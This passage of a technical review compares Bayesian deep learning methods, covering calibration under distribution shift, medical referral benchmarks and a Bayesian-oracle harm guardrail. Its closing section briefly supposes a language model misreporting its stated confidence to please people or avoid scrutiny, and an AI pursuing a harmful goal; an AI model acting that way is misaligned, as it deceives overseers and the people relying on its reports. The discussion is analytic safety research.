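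Balabanov and colleagues used the same samples to judge dropout. They trained 50 networks with dropout and ran each one once per image with units switched off at random. This ensemble picked the same class as HMC on 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, against 92.5% for 50 ordinary networks, and the total variation distance between its predictions and HMC's was 0.080, against 0.100 for the ordinary networks. Its accuracy of 90.82% and ECE of 0.057 also nearly matched HMC's. But they had tuned the dropout rates to match the HMC results, which accounts for some of the resemblance. They also report no figures for a single dropout network, which is what most tables list as "MC dropout". On a small two-dimensional problem, the dropout ensembles were less faithful than ordinary ensembles.

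### The dispute over cold posteriors

A year before the HMC experiment, Wenzel and colleagues had argued that the true posterior predicts badly. They sampled from

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\bigl(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature. Unlike temperature scaling, this changes the distribution over weights. $T=1$ gives the standard posterior, and a smaller $T$ gives a narrower, "cold" one. With $T=0.1$, the network learns as if every training image appeared ten times and the prior were ten times as strong. If a weight's posterior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05, cooling to $T=0.01$ shrinks that to 0.005.

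Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs with a small-batch sampler and averaged the predictions of 27 networks. At temperature $T=1$, which gives the standard Bayesian posterior, the average did worse than a single network trained with SGD. Its accuracy and likelihood improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and even at $T=0.0001$ it beat both SGD and the standard posterior. Lowering the temperature also improved the Brier score and expected calibration error. A text classifier on IMDB did best with $T$ between about 0.01 and 0.2.

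If Bayes' rule, the prior and the likelihood were all right, $T=1$ should be best on average. So they looked for the faulty part:

| Suspected cause | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate sampling | Compare with HMC on tiny networks and synthetic data | The two samplers nearly agreed, and $T=1$ was best |
| Noise from small batches | Batch sizes from 32 to 256 | Cold posteriors won at every size |
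| Batch normalisation and augmentation | A ResNet without them | Cold posteriors still won, in a "slightly inconclusive" test |
| Width of the prior | Several prior variances | Cold posteriors won with all of them |
| Size of the network | Fully connected networks of varying depth and width | Larger networks did best at lower temperatures |

They also drew networks from the standard Gaussian prior and found that each assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to just a few classes. That is a strange assumption to make before seeing any data, and they considered the prior a likely cause, though perhaps not the only one.

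Izmailov and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. HMC at $T=1$ beat SGD on the same kinds of network, and on IMDB it had better accuracy and likelihood than at any other temperature they tried. They also read the inconclusive test differently, as showing near-optimal results at $T=1$ once augmentation and batch normalisation were gone. To find which of the two mattered, they reran the original sampling code:

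| Batch normalisation | Augmented images | Accuracy (%), $T=1$ | Accuracy (%), $T=0.1$ | NLL, $T=1$ | NLL, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| No | Yes | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Yes | No | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No | No | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmented images and lowered it by two to three points without them. The direction of the effect was the same with or without batch normalisation. Izmailov and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that, with random crops and mirror images, the network trains on more than 50,000 distinct pictures, so counting each original once understates the evidence, and cooling compensates.

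That explains much of the effect on CIFAR-10, but the practical problem remains. The best accuracy in the table, 91.12%, comes from a cold posterior with augmented images. To get the accuracy that augmentation brings, a user has to abandon the standard posterior or find a proper likelihood for augmented data.

Later work has made augmentation one of several causes of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports experiments in which each of these three factors produced the effect alone. The curation explanation, proposed by Laurence Aitchison, is that benchmark builders keep mainly images with clear labels, so each label carries more evidence than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*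 (2024) gives a more general condition, supported by theory and experiments, that cooling helps only if the standard posterior underfits the data. This fits the augmentation result, since a likelihood that undercounts the evidence leaves the posterior too wide, and its samples then fit the training labels poorly.

In *Position*, their 2026 call for a return to sampling, Emanuel Sommer and David Rügamer attribute much of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and reject the idea that the posterior is the wrong target. They advocate sampling, but the HMC and augmentation experiments support their view for image classifiers. Wenzel and colleagues' narrower claim also still holds, because the posterior obtained by adding a sampler to a standard training recipe predicts badly.

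The dispute affects how to read the benchmark tables, because many of the "Bayesian" methods in them already used cold posteriors. Osawa's group gave extra weight to augmented images, which Wenzel and colleagues treat as making the KL penalty five or ten times weaker than the standard one. Ashukha and colleagues weakened the penalty far more. Heek and Kalchbrenner sampled at an effective temperature of 1/5, also because of data augmentation. Their sampler reached 77.5% on ImageNet against 76.2% for SGD with batch normalisation, after about ten times as much training. These results show that averaging over a narrowed posterior can work well, but they do not test the standard posterior. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

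### Uncertainty in the gaps between data

HMC samples expose approximation errors in the average. Some errors follow directly from the form of $q(w)$, and they appear most clearly where a network has seen no data. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units shows this for MC dropout. Let $a_u(x)$ be the input to hidden unit $u$, $v_u$ the weight leaving it, and $r$ the dropout rate. Dropout on the hidden units gives the output a variance of

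$$\mathrm{var}\,f(x)=r(1-r)\sum_u v_u^2\,\max\bigl(0,a_u(x)\bigr)^2$$

Each $a_u(x)$ changes linearly with $x$, so each squared term is convex, and so is their sum. Between two inputs, the variance therefore cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, it must also be low everywhere in between, even if there is no training data there.

Foong, Burt, Li and Turner proved limits of this kind for both MC dropout and factorised Gaussians in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). In simple cases with one hidden layer, neither approximation can be much more uncertain between two well-separated groups of data than at the groups. Exact inference on the same networks did not have this flaw, so the approximation caused it. For deeper networks, they proved that suitable distributions of both kinds exist,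 but in their experiments variational training often failed to find them.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained dropout networks with two hidden layers on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the data. They compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process, whose posterior has an exact formula, and with a small Bayesian network sampled by a self-tuning version of HMC. The intervals of both reference methods widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while those of MC dropout stayed about equally wide everywhere.

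The same thing happened in two dimensions, where the training points surrounded a circular hole. Inside the hole, the dropout network made large errors, but its reported variance did not rise. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts produced intervals closer to the reference ones, because their predictions differed most where data were missing. However, this requires training several networks, as a deep ensemble does, and dropout was meant to avoid that computation.

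These experiments count against MC dropout as a guide to where data are missing, but they are limited. The dropout network used ReLU units and the sampled network used smoother tanh units, so the references were exact or nearly exact answers for models other than the dropout network. Nobody sampled the dropout network's posterior. Djupskås and colleagues used one dropout rate, 0.15, and say that fully rejecting the method would take further experiments. Regression on a curve also differs greatly from image classification, where dropout ensembles came close to HMC.

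### Cheaper sampling since 2025

If poor approximations are the problem, better ones may help, provided they run fast enough to be practical. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) reported that sampling still took considerably longer than ordinary training, even for small networks. By May 2026, *Position* reported that sampling took about as long as the initial training, compared with 10 or 100 times as long for older methods. The newer methods are faster because they start each chain at an already trained network and run several short chains in parallel. By contrast, HMC had to find good regions by itself and used the full training set at every step.

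*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) extended this to larger image classifiers. Its sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, turning according to gradients from small batches, and the noise in those gradients supplies the randomness. That noise is stronger for some weights than others, which would bias the samples, so the sampler rescales each weight by an estimate of the noise in its gradient. It also undoes any step whose numerical error is unusually large.

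| Data and network | Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | 89.95 | 0.303 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | 91.40 | 0.258 |
| | New sampler | 91.35 | 0.260 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, vision transformer | Deep ensemble | 76.88 | 0.986 |
| | Cyclical SGLD | 76.38 | 0.782 |
| | New sampler | 77.32 | 0.771 |

Sampling around each trained network lowered NLL by 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on the ImageNet classes compared with the ensemble. An older sampler, cyclical SGLD, did about as well on CIFAR-10, so the new sampler's main advantage is that it needs less tuning. In a small language model, the new sampler improved on the ensemble at every starting step size tried, while another standard sampler failed badly at some. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are also well below the 94% that a well-trained ordinary ResNet-18 reaches.

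Better scores do not prove a better posterior. At this scale, the main results include no comparison with HMC. On three small regression problems, Sommer and colleagues compared their basic small-batch sampler with a version that uses all the data at each step, giving both the same number of passes through the data. They conclude that the gap closed entirely, but it did so on only two of the datasets. On Energy, the average log-likelihood was 2.02 against 2.20, a difference of several standard deviations.

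Prediction has become the larger computational burden. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that averaging over the samples of a modern Bayesian network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as one ordinary prediction, even when ten processors share the work. They propose compressing a large set of samples into a small one that predicts almost as well, and they call for public collections of samples for testing such methods. They also concede that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged in a network of realistic size.

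## Calibration under changed data and what it means for safety

Suppose a Bayesian method halves expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10. To conclude that it makes a deployed system safer, one has to assume that the improvement holds when the data change, that people or programs make better decisions because of it, and that this kind of uncertainty is relevant to the ways current AI systems can cause harm. Researchers have tested the first two assumptions in some detail and the third much less.

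### Corrupted test images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison under distribution shift. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 sets of images corrupted in the same way as the CIFAR-10-C images in the HMC experiment. The table shows the median and upper-quartile ECE over those sets.

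| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
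| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data, and that methods that account for epistemic uncertainty clearly beat temperature scaling as the shift grows. Their results strongly support the second claim only for ensembles. On the harder CIFAR-10 corruptions, temperature scaling, MC dropout and variational inference had almost the same ECE. On ImageNet, dropout had a lower ECE than the ordinary network but a worse median Brier score, 0.754 against 0.733.

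Temperature scaling works less well under shift because its one parameter, the temperature, is fitted to unshifted images. In the earlier two-class example, a temperature of 2.31 converted an average logit gap of 4 into 85% confidence, which matched the accuracy. If a dirty lens cuts accuracy to 60% but shrinks the gap only to 3.5, the corrected confidence is 82%, which is better than the uncorrected 97% but still 22 points too high. On a dataset of advertising clicks, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by scrambling some of the inputs, temperature scaling gave a slightly worse Brier score than no correction.

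Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but the team could not get it to work on ImageNet.

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested newer methods on the same kinds of corruption. They also used a signed version of ECE, which does not take absolute values. A negative score means a network is overconfident overall, and a positive score means it is underconfident.

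| Method, ResNet-20 | Accuracy, clean images (%) | Accuracy, strongest corruption (%) | Signed error, clean | Signed error, strongest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5 | 68.9 | −0.045 | −0.217 |
| MC dropout | 92.7 | 62.9 | +0.007 | −0.141 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 89.8 | 58.4 | −0.046 | −0.268 |
| IVON, an early version | 84.2 | 61.7 | +0.024 | −0.086 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 69.6 | +0.042 | −0.012 |
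| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 73.3 | +0.003 | −0.075 |

Every method moved towards overconfidence as the images got worse. SWAG ended up well calibrated partly because it began underconfident, which offset this shift. The same happened to a lesser degree with the reference HMC samples. A user who saw only the clean-image scores would have preferred MC dropout to SWAG and got a network about 14 points overconfident on the worst images.

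Across the 15 methods other than HMC in the full results, the rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE at the strongest corruption is about −0.1, so a method's ECE on clean images did not help predict its ECE on strongly corrupted ones. For accuracy, the correlation is about 0.55.

### Shifts that occur in practice

Blur added by a program is a crude stand-in for the changes a system meets in use, so Seligmann and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. One task is to recognise animals in camera-trap photographs from new locations. Another is to classify buildings and land use in satellite images from later years than the training images, scored on the region of the world where the network does worst. A third is to detect toxic comments, which are grouped by the people they mention and scored on the group where the network does worst. All these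 networks started from pretrained weights, and Bayes by Backprop was applied only to the last layer.

| Method | Animals: accuracy (%) | Animals: ECE | Satellite, worst region: accuracy (%) | Satellite, worst region: ECE | Comments, worst group: accuracy (%) | Comments, worst group: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.8 | 0.140 | 31.0 | 0.526 | 42.0 | 0.353 |
| MC dropout | 71.0 | 0.138 | 30.7 | 0.520 | 32.6 | 0.417 |
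| Bayes by Backprop | 71.8 | 0.097 | 30.6 | 0.448 | 53.7 | 0.362 |
| SWAG | 73.3 | 0.117 | 30.8 | 0.501 | 44.8 | 0.197 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2 | 0.019 | 34.2 | 0.271 | 41.9 | 0.349 |

On both image tasks, the single-network Bayesian methods gave modest gains at best. The ensemble gave large gains, but its confidence on satellite images of the worst region was still 27 points too high. Ensembles did not help with the text classifiers. Seligmann and colleagues suspect this is because the members start from the same pretrained weights and so end up with similar solutions.

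The comment classifier is the most worrying case for safety. The ordinary network was 91.6% accurate over all comments, with an ECE of 0.012. On the worst group, it was right less than half the time, yet its average confidence was about 77%. A model can therefore have a low average calibration error and still fail confidently on comments about one group of people, even without a shift in the overall data.

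Newer work on regression supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tests on seven datasets whether prediction intervals contain the true value as often as they should. On familiar data, intervals from Bayesian networks, MC dropout and deep ensembles contained it 96% of the time on average and at least 92% of the time on every dataset. Coverage fell under mild shift and fell sharply under severe shift, where no method that had to answer every case kept its target coverage.

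### Uncertainty and the cost of mistakes

Calibration matters because people act on probabilities. If missing a disease is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, treating a patient is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeds 5%.

Suppose ten of 100 patients are ill. One network gives every patient a 10% probability of illness. This is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who follows it treats all 100 patients, 90 of them unnecessarily. Another network gives 2% to 80 patients, none of whom are ill, and 30% to the other 20, of whom ten are ill. Its probabilities are off by 5.6 percentage points on average, but a doctor who follows it treats only those 20 patients, including all ten who are ill.

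Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that this is a general fault of ECE. The total loss from yes-or-no decisions is the sum of the losses from each case, while the effect of one prediction on ECE depends on the other predictions in its bin. No weighting of false positives against false negatives can make a ranking by ECE agree with a ranking by total loss.

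Proper scores do correspond to costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm and $1-c$ the cost of a missed case, so that acting is right when the predicted probability $f$ exceeds $c$. For a patient who is ill, averaging the cost evenly over all values of $c$ gives

$$2\int_0^1 (1-c)\,\mathbf 1(f\le c)\,dc=(1-f)^2$$

which is the Brier score for one probability. The Brier score therefore suits someone who has no idea which mistake is worse. Accuracy assumes that both are equally bad, and NLL puts most of its weight on extreme cases where one kind of mistake costs almost nothing. Schneider and colleagues consider all three assumptions poor, because in many real decisions a missed case is known to be much worse. They recommend averaging over a plausible range of costs instead.

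### Referral

Uncertainty can also be used for referral, or selective prediction, in which the system handles the cases it is most certain about and sends the rest to a person. Suppose a network reads ten scans and gets two wrong, and a doctor has time to review three. If both mistakes are among the three least certain predictions, the network makes no errors on the other seven. If both are among the seven most certain, its accuracy on the scans it keeps is 71%, compared with 80% on all ten.

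The order of the cases determines which scans go to the doctor here, and with two classes temperature scaling can't change that order, however much it lowers ECE.

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark around this idea in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. Diabetic retinopathy is a retinal disease that can cause blindness. They trained networks with about 2.5 million weights on 35,126 retinal photographs to distinguish sight-threatening cases from others, using nine random seeds for each method. The accuracy figures below cover only the images that each network kept.

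| Method | Same source as training: none referred (%) | Same source: half referred (%) | Photographs from India: none referred (%) | Photographs from India: half referred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |

The ordinary network and MC dropout used the same trained weights, so the difference between them comes only from averaging over random passes. That difference is some of the best evidence that a Bayesian method can improve a decision without improving accuracy.

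The ranking also contradicted the small regression tests the field had relied on. An earlier compilation of those tests gave the factorised Gaussian an average rank of 7.5 and MC dropout 12.1 (lower is better), but dropout did better than the factorised Gaussian on the retinal images. Filos and colleagues conclude that methods had in effect overfitted to the small tests.

That conclusion is less certain because the dropout figures commonly quoted for those tests came from networks trained for only 40 epochs, and because the Filos team gave the Gaussian network fewer filters to keep its parameter count equal to the others'. The team also included Gal, a co-inventor of MC dropout.

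### Referral after a change of country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended the benchmark with a much larger network (ResNet-50), more than 400 tuning configurations and at least six seeds per method. On photographs from the training source, the ordinary network now gained about as much from referral as dropout did. Referring half the images raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 88.6% to 95.9% and dropout's from 90.9% to 97.4%. Dropout was still more accurate, but it had lost most of its advantage at identifying doubtful cases.

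Band and colleagues then tested two shifts. In one, networks trained on cases of at most moderate disease had to classify severe ones. Referral worked, and MC dropout made no mistakes on the rest once it had referred about half the images. The ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. Other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network.

The second shift was from American training photographs to Indian test photographs, which came from different equipment and patients. AUROC in this table measures how well the predicted probability separates people with sight-threatening disease from everyone else, counting only the images the network kept.

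| Method | AUROC (%), none referred | AUROC (%), half referred | AUROC (%), 70% referred | Accuracy (%), none referred | Accuracy (%), half referred | Accuracy (%), 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| MC dropout | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Factorised Gaussian | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |

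With no referral, every network had a higher AUROC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, so someone checking only that score would have approved them all. Referral failed for the ordinary network. After referring 70% of the images, it was less accurate on the rest than it had been with no referral. AUROC also collapsed, but that is hard to interpret because the mix of patients changes with the referral rate. The drop in accuracy is enough to show that this network's confidence no longer identified its mistakes.

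The factorised Gaussian held up best, though it was the least accurate of the four on American images. A hospital that chose its method by testing on American photographs would have picked dropout. Referring half the Indian images would then have gained it 1.3 points, compared with 8.0 for the Gaussian. This result favours Bayesian training under shift. It also shows that it is hard to know in advance which Bayesian method to use, since the same approximation did worse than dropout on Indian images in the 2019 benchmark.

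### Medical studies in 2026

Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, froze a pretrained retinal model and compared several final layers. On 366 photographs from an Indian dataset, an ordinary layer missed 17 people who needed a specialist and raised 27 false alarms. The variational layer chosen for sensitivity missed 6 and raised 33 false alarms. A layer that approximates a Gaussian process missed 3, and after it referred the 73 least certain cases, it missed nobody among the rest.

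On a second dataset, without retraining, the last of these layers missed 616 of 844 people who needed a specialist. Referring the least certain 20% of cases still left 519 of those people undetected among the rest.

Variational layers trained on the second dataset did better. The one chosen for sensitivity missed 129 people who needed a specialist, against 188 for an ordinary layer, and referring 20% of the cases cut that to 72. But it also raised 307 false alarms against 199, and its AUROC for identifying those people was no higher (0.863 against 0.869). It had mostly traded missed cases for false alarms, which an ordinary network can also do by lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 3%, the ordinary layer missed nobody but raised 928 false alarms among about 1,034 people.

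Mardhani gives no referral results for the ordinary layer, so the study doesn't establish whether that layer's plain confidence would have identified the doubtful cases equally well. For the variational layer, referral based on plain confidence left 72 missed cases, compared with 83 for mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* measures something closer to what a doctor needs, the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. On chest X-rays, a plain variational network was 95% accurate but scored only 0.43. Since only 5% of its predictions were wrong, more than half of all images must have been classified correctly but flagged as uncertain, so a doctor who reviewed every flagged image would save little time.

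MC dropout scored 0.63 with 93% accuracy. A new training loss that penalises confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers raised the variational network's score to 0.90 and its accuracy to 97%. These are single runs, and the three classes came from different image archives, so the networks may have partly learned to recognise the archive. The result still suggests that a posterior does not guarantee that a network is more uncertain when it is wrong, and that training for this directly can help more than changing the approximation.

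### Language models

The AI systems that now raise the largest safety questions are mostly language models, and few of the benchmarks above involve similar systems. Bayesian fine-tuning with IVON or a variant of LoRA has lowered ECE on question-answering and mathematics tests, for models of up to 30 billion weights. There is less evidence on shifted data. When Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to predict star ratings from product reviews, a variational last layer was more accurate on new reviewers than ordinary training (69.5% against 65.5%) but also significantly more overconfident.

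A language model's confidence is also less clearly defined. The model gives probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, and the same correct answer can take many forms, so none of those probabilities alone is the probability that the answer is right. Researchers often ask the model to state its confidence instead, and that statement is itself generated text.

Training after pretraining can damage calibration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) found that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but that later training as an assistant weakened the match. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame how most tests are scored. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so training towards such tests encourages guessing.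 They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$.

If they are right, a distribution over weights would not cure the problem, because every weight setting would have learned from the same rewards.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked the leading models of early 2025 to answer very hard expert questions and state their confidence. Calibration errors were above 70 percentage points, meaning that the models were usually wrong and usually sure. Part of this error comes from question selection, because the exam accepted only questions that strong models had already failed, and even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen this way. Those models are also old by now, so the figure shows how badly stated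 confidence could fail on unfamiliar questions in 2025, but not how today's models behave.

### Calibration scores and general capability

A safety score may improve because models get better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, a word they use for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of many general benchmarks into one capability score per language model, then measured how strongly scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it across models.

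Among the calibration metrics, the Brier score followed general capability very closely, while a calibration error similar to ECE did not. This is expected, since higher accuracy alone can improve a Brier score or NLL. A lower Brier score or NLL reported as a safety result may therefore reflect only better accuracy.

This argument supports measuring ECE separately, while the argument from decision costs counts against it. Reporting accuracy and a proper score after temperature scaling, with calibration error beside them, addresses both arguments. A property closely linked with capability can still be important. The link only means that the property would probably have improved without special research.

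### Bounding the risk of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a Bayesian posterior as a safety guardrail. Before an AI system acts, a separate program estimates the probability that the action will cause harm. The program keeps a posterior over theories of how the world works. Averaging over these theories could hide a serious risk, so the proposal instead uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

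A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $D_t$ the data so far. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{P(\tau^*\mid D_t)}=\frac{1}{P(\tau^*)}\cdot\frac{P(D_t)}{P(D_t\mid\tau^*)}$$

If the true theory generates the data, the last ratio starts at one and never grows on average. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then says that the chance of its ever reaching $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, and

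$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{\tau:\;P(\tau\mid D_t)\,\ge\,\delta P(\tau^*)}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau)$$

The data need not be independent, which matters for a system whose own actions change what it sees next.

Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm from some action under each is 0.1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. The average risk is 0.9%. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the true theory had a prior probability of at least 0.1, every theory with a posterior above 0.5% counts as plausible. The bound on the risk is then 60%, and the guardrail blocks the action. Once further data lower the third theory's posterior below 0.5%, the bound drops to 2%.

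The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. One of the theories must be true, its prior probability must not be tiny, the posterior must be correct, and the program must be able to identify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues treat several of these as open problems, along with overcaution. If the set of theories is rich enough, some plausible theory will predict disaster from almost any action, and the guardrail will block so much that it is useless.

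The experiments on neural networks give further reasons for doubt. A Gaussian around one trained network represents small variations on a single explanation, so it may omit the rival theory that predicts harm. The bound matters most in unfamiliar situations, where approximate posteriors have been least reliable. Even the HMC samples, which took a great deal of computation, did badly on corrupted images.

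Tiny risks are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 10,000 cases, one needs about 30,000 cases without it, three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. Those cases would also have to resemble the ones the system will face.

These points are problems with today's approximations more than with the mathematics. A proof that a cautious posterior bounds the risk is still useful because it shows what an approximation would have to get right.

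### Harms that calibration does not address

Good calibration does not restrict what a system uses its predictions for. An AI system pursuing a harmful goal could estimate its chance of success perfectly, and better calibration would make it more effective.

Calibration tests also assume that a system acts on the confidence it reports. This assumption is safe for an image classifier, whose only output is its softmax output. A language model that states its confidence in words may report 95% because people prefer confident answers, or 50% to avoid scrutiny. A posterior over the weights does not prevent this misreporting.

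Deliberate attacks also break the link between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a classifier assigns 99% confidence to 5,000 images and gets 50 of them wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. An attacker who finds those 50 images, or learns to construct others like them, can submit only images of that kind. The classifier is then wrong every time at 99% confidence, and a rule that refers only uncertain cases to a person lets all of the errors through.
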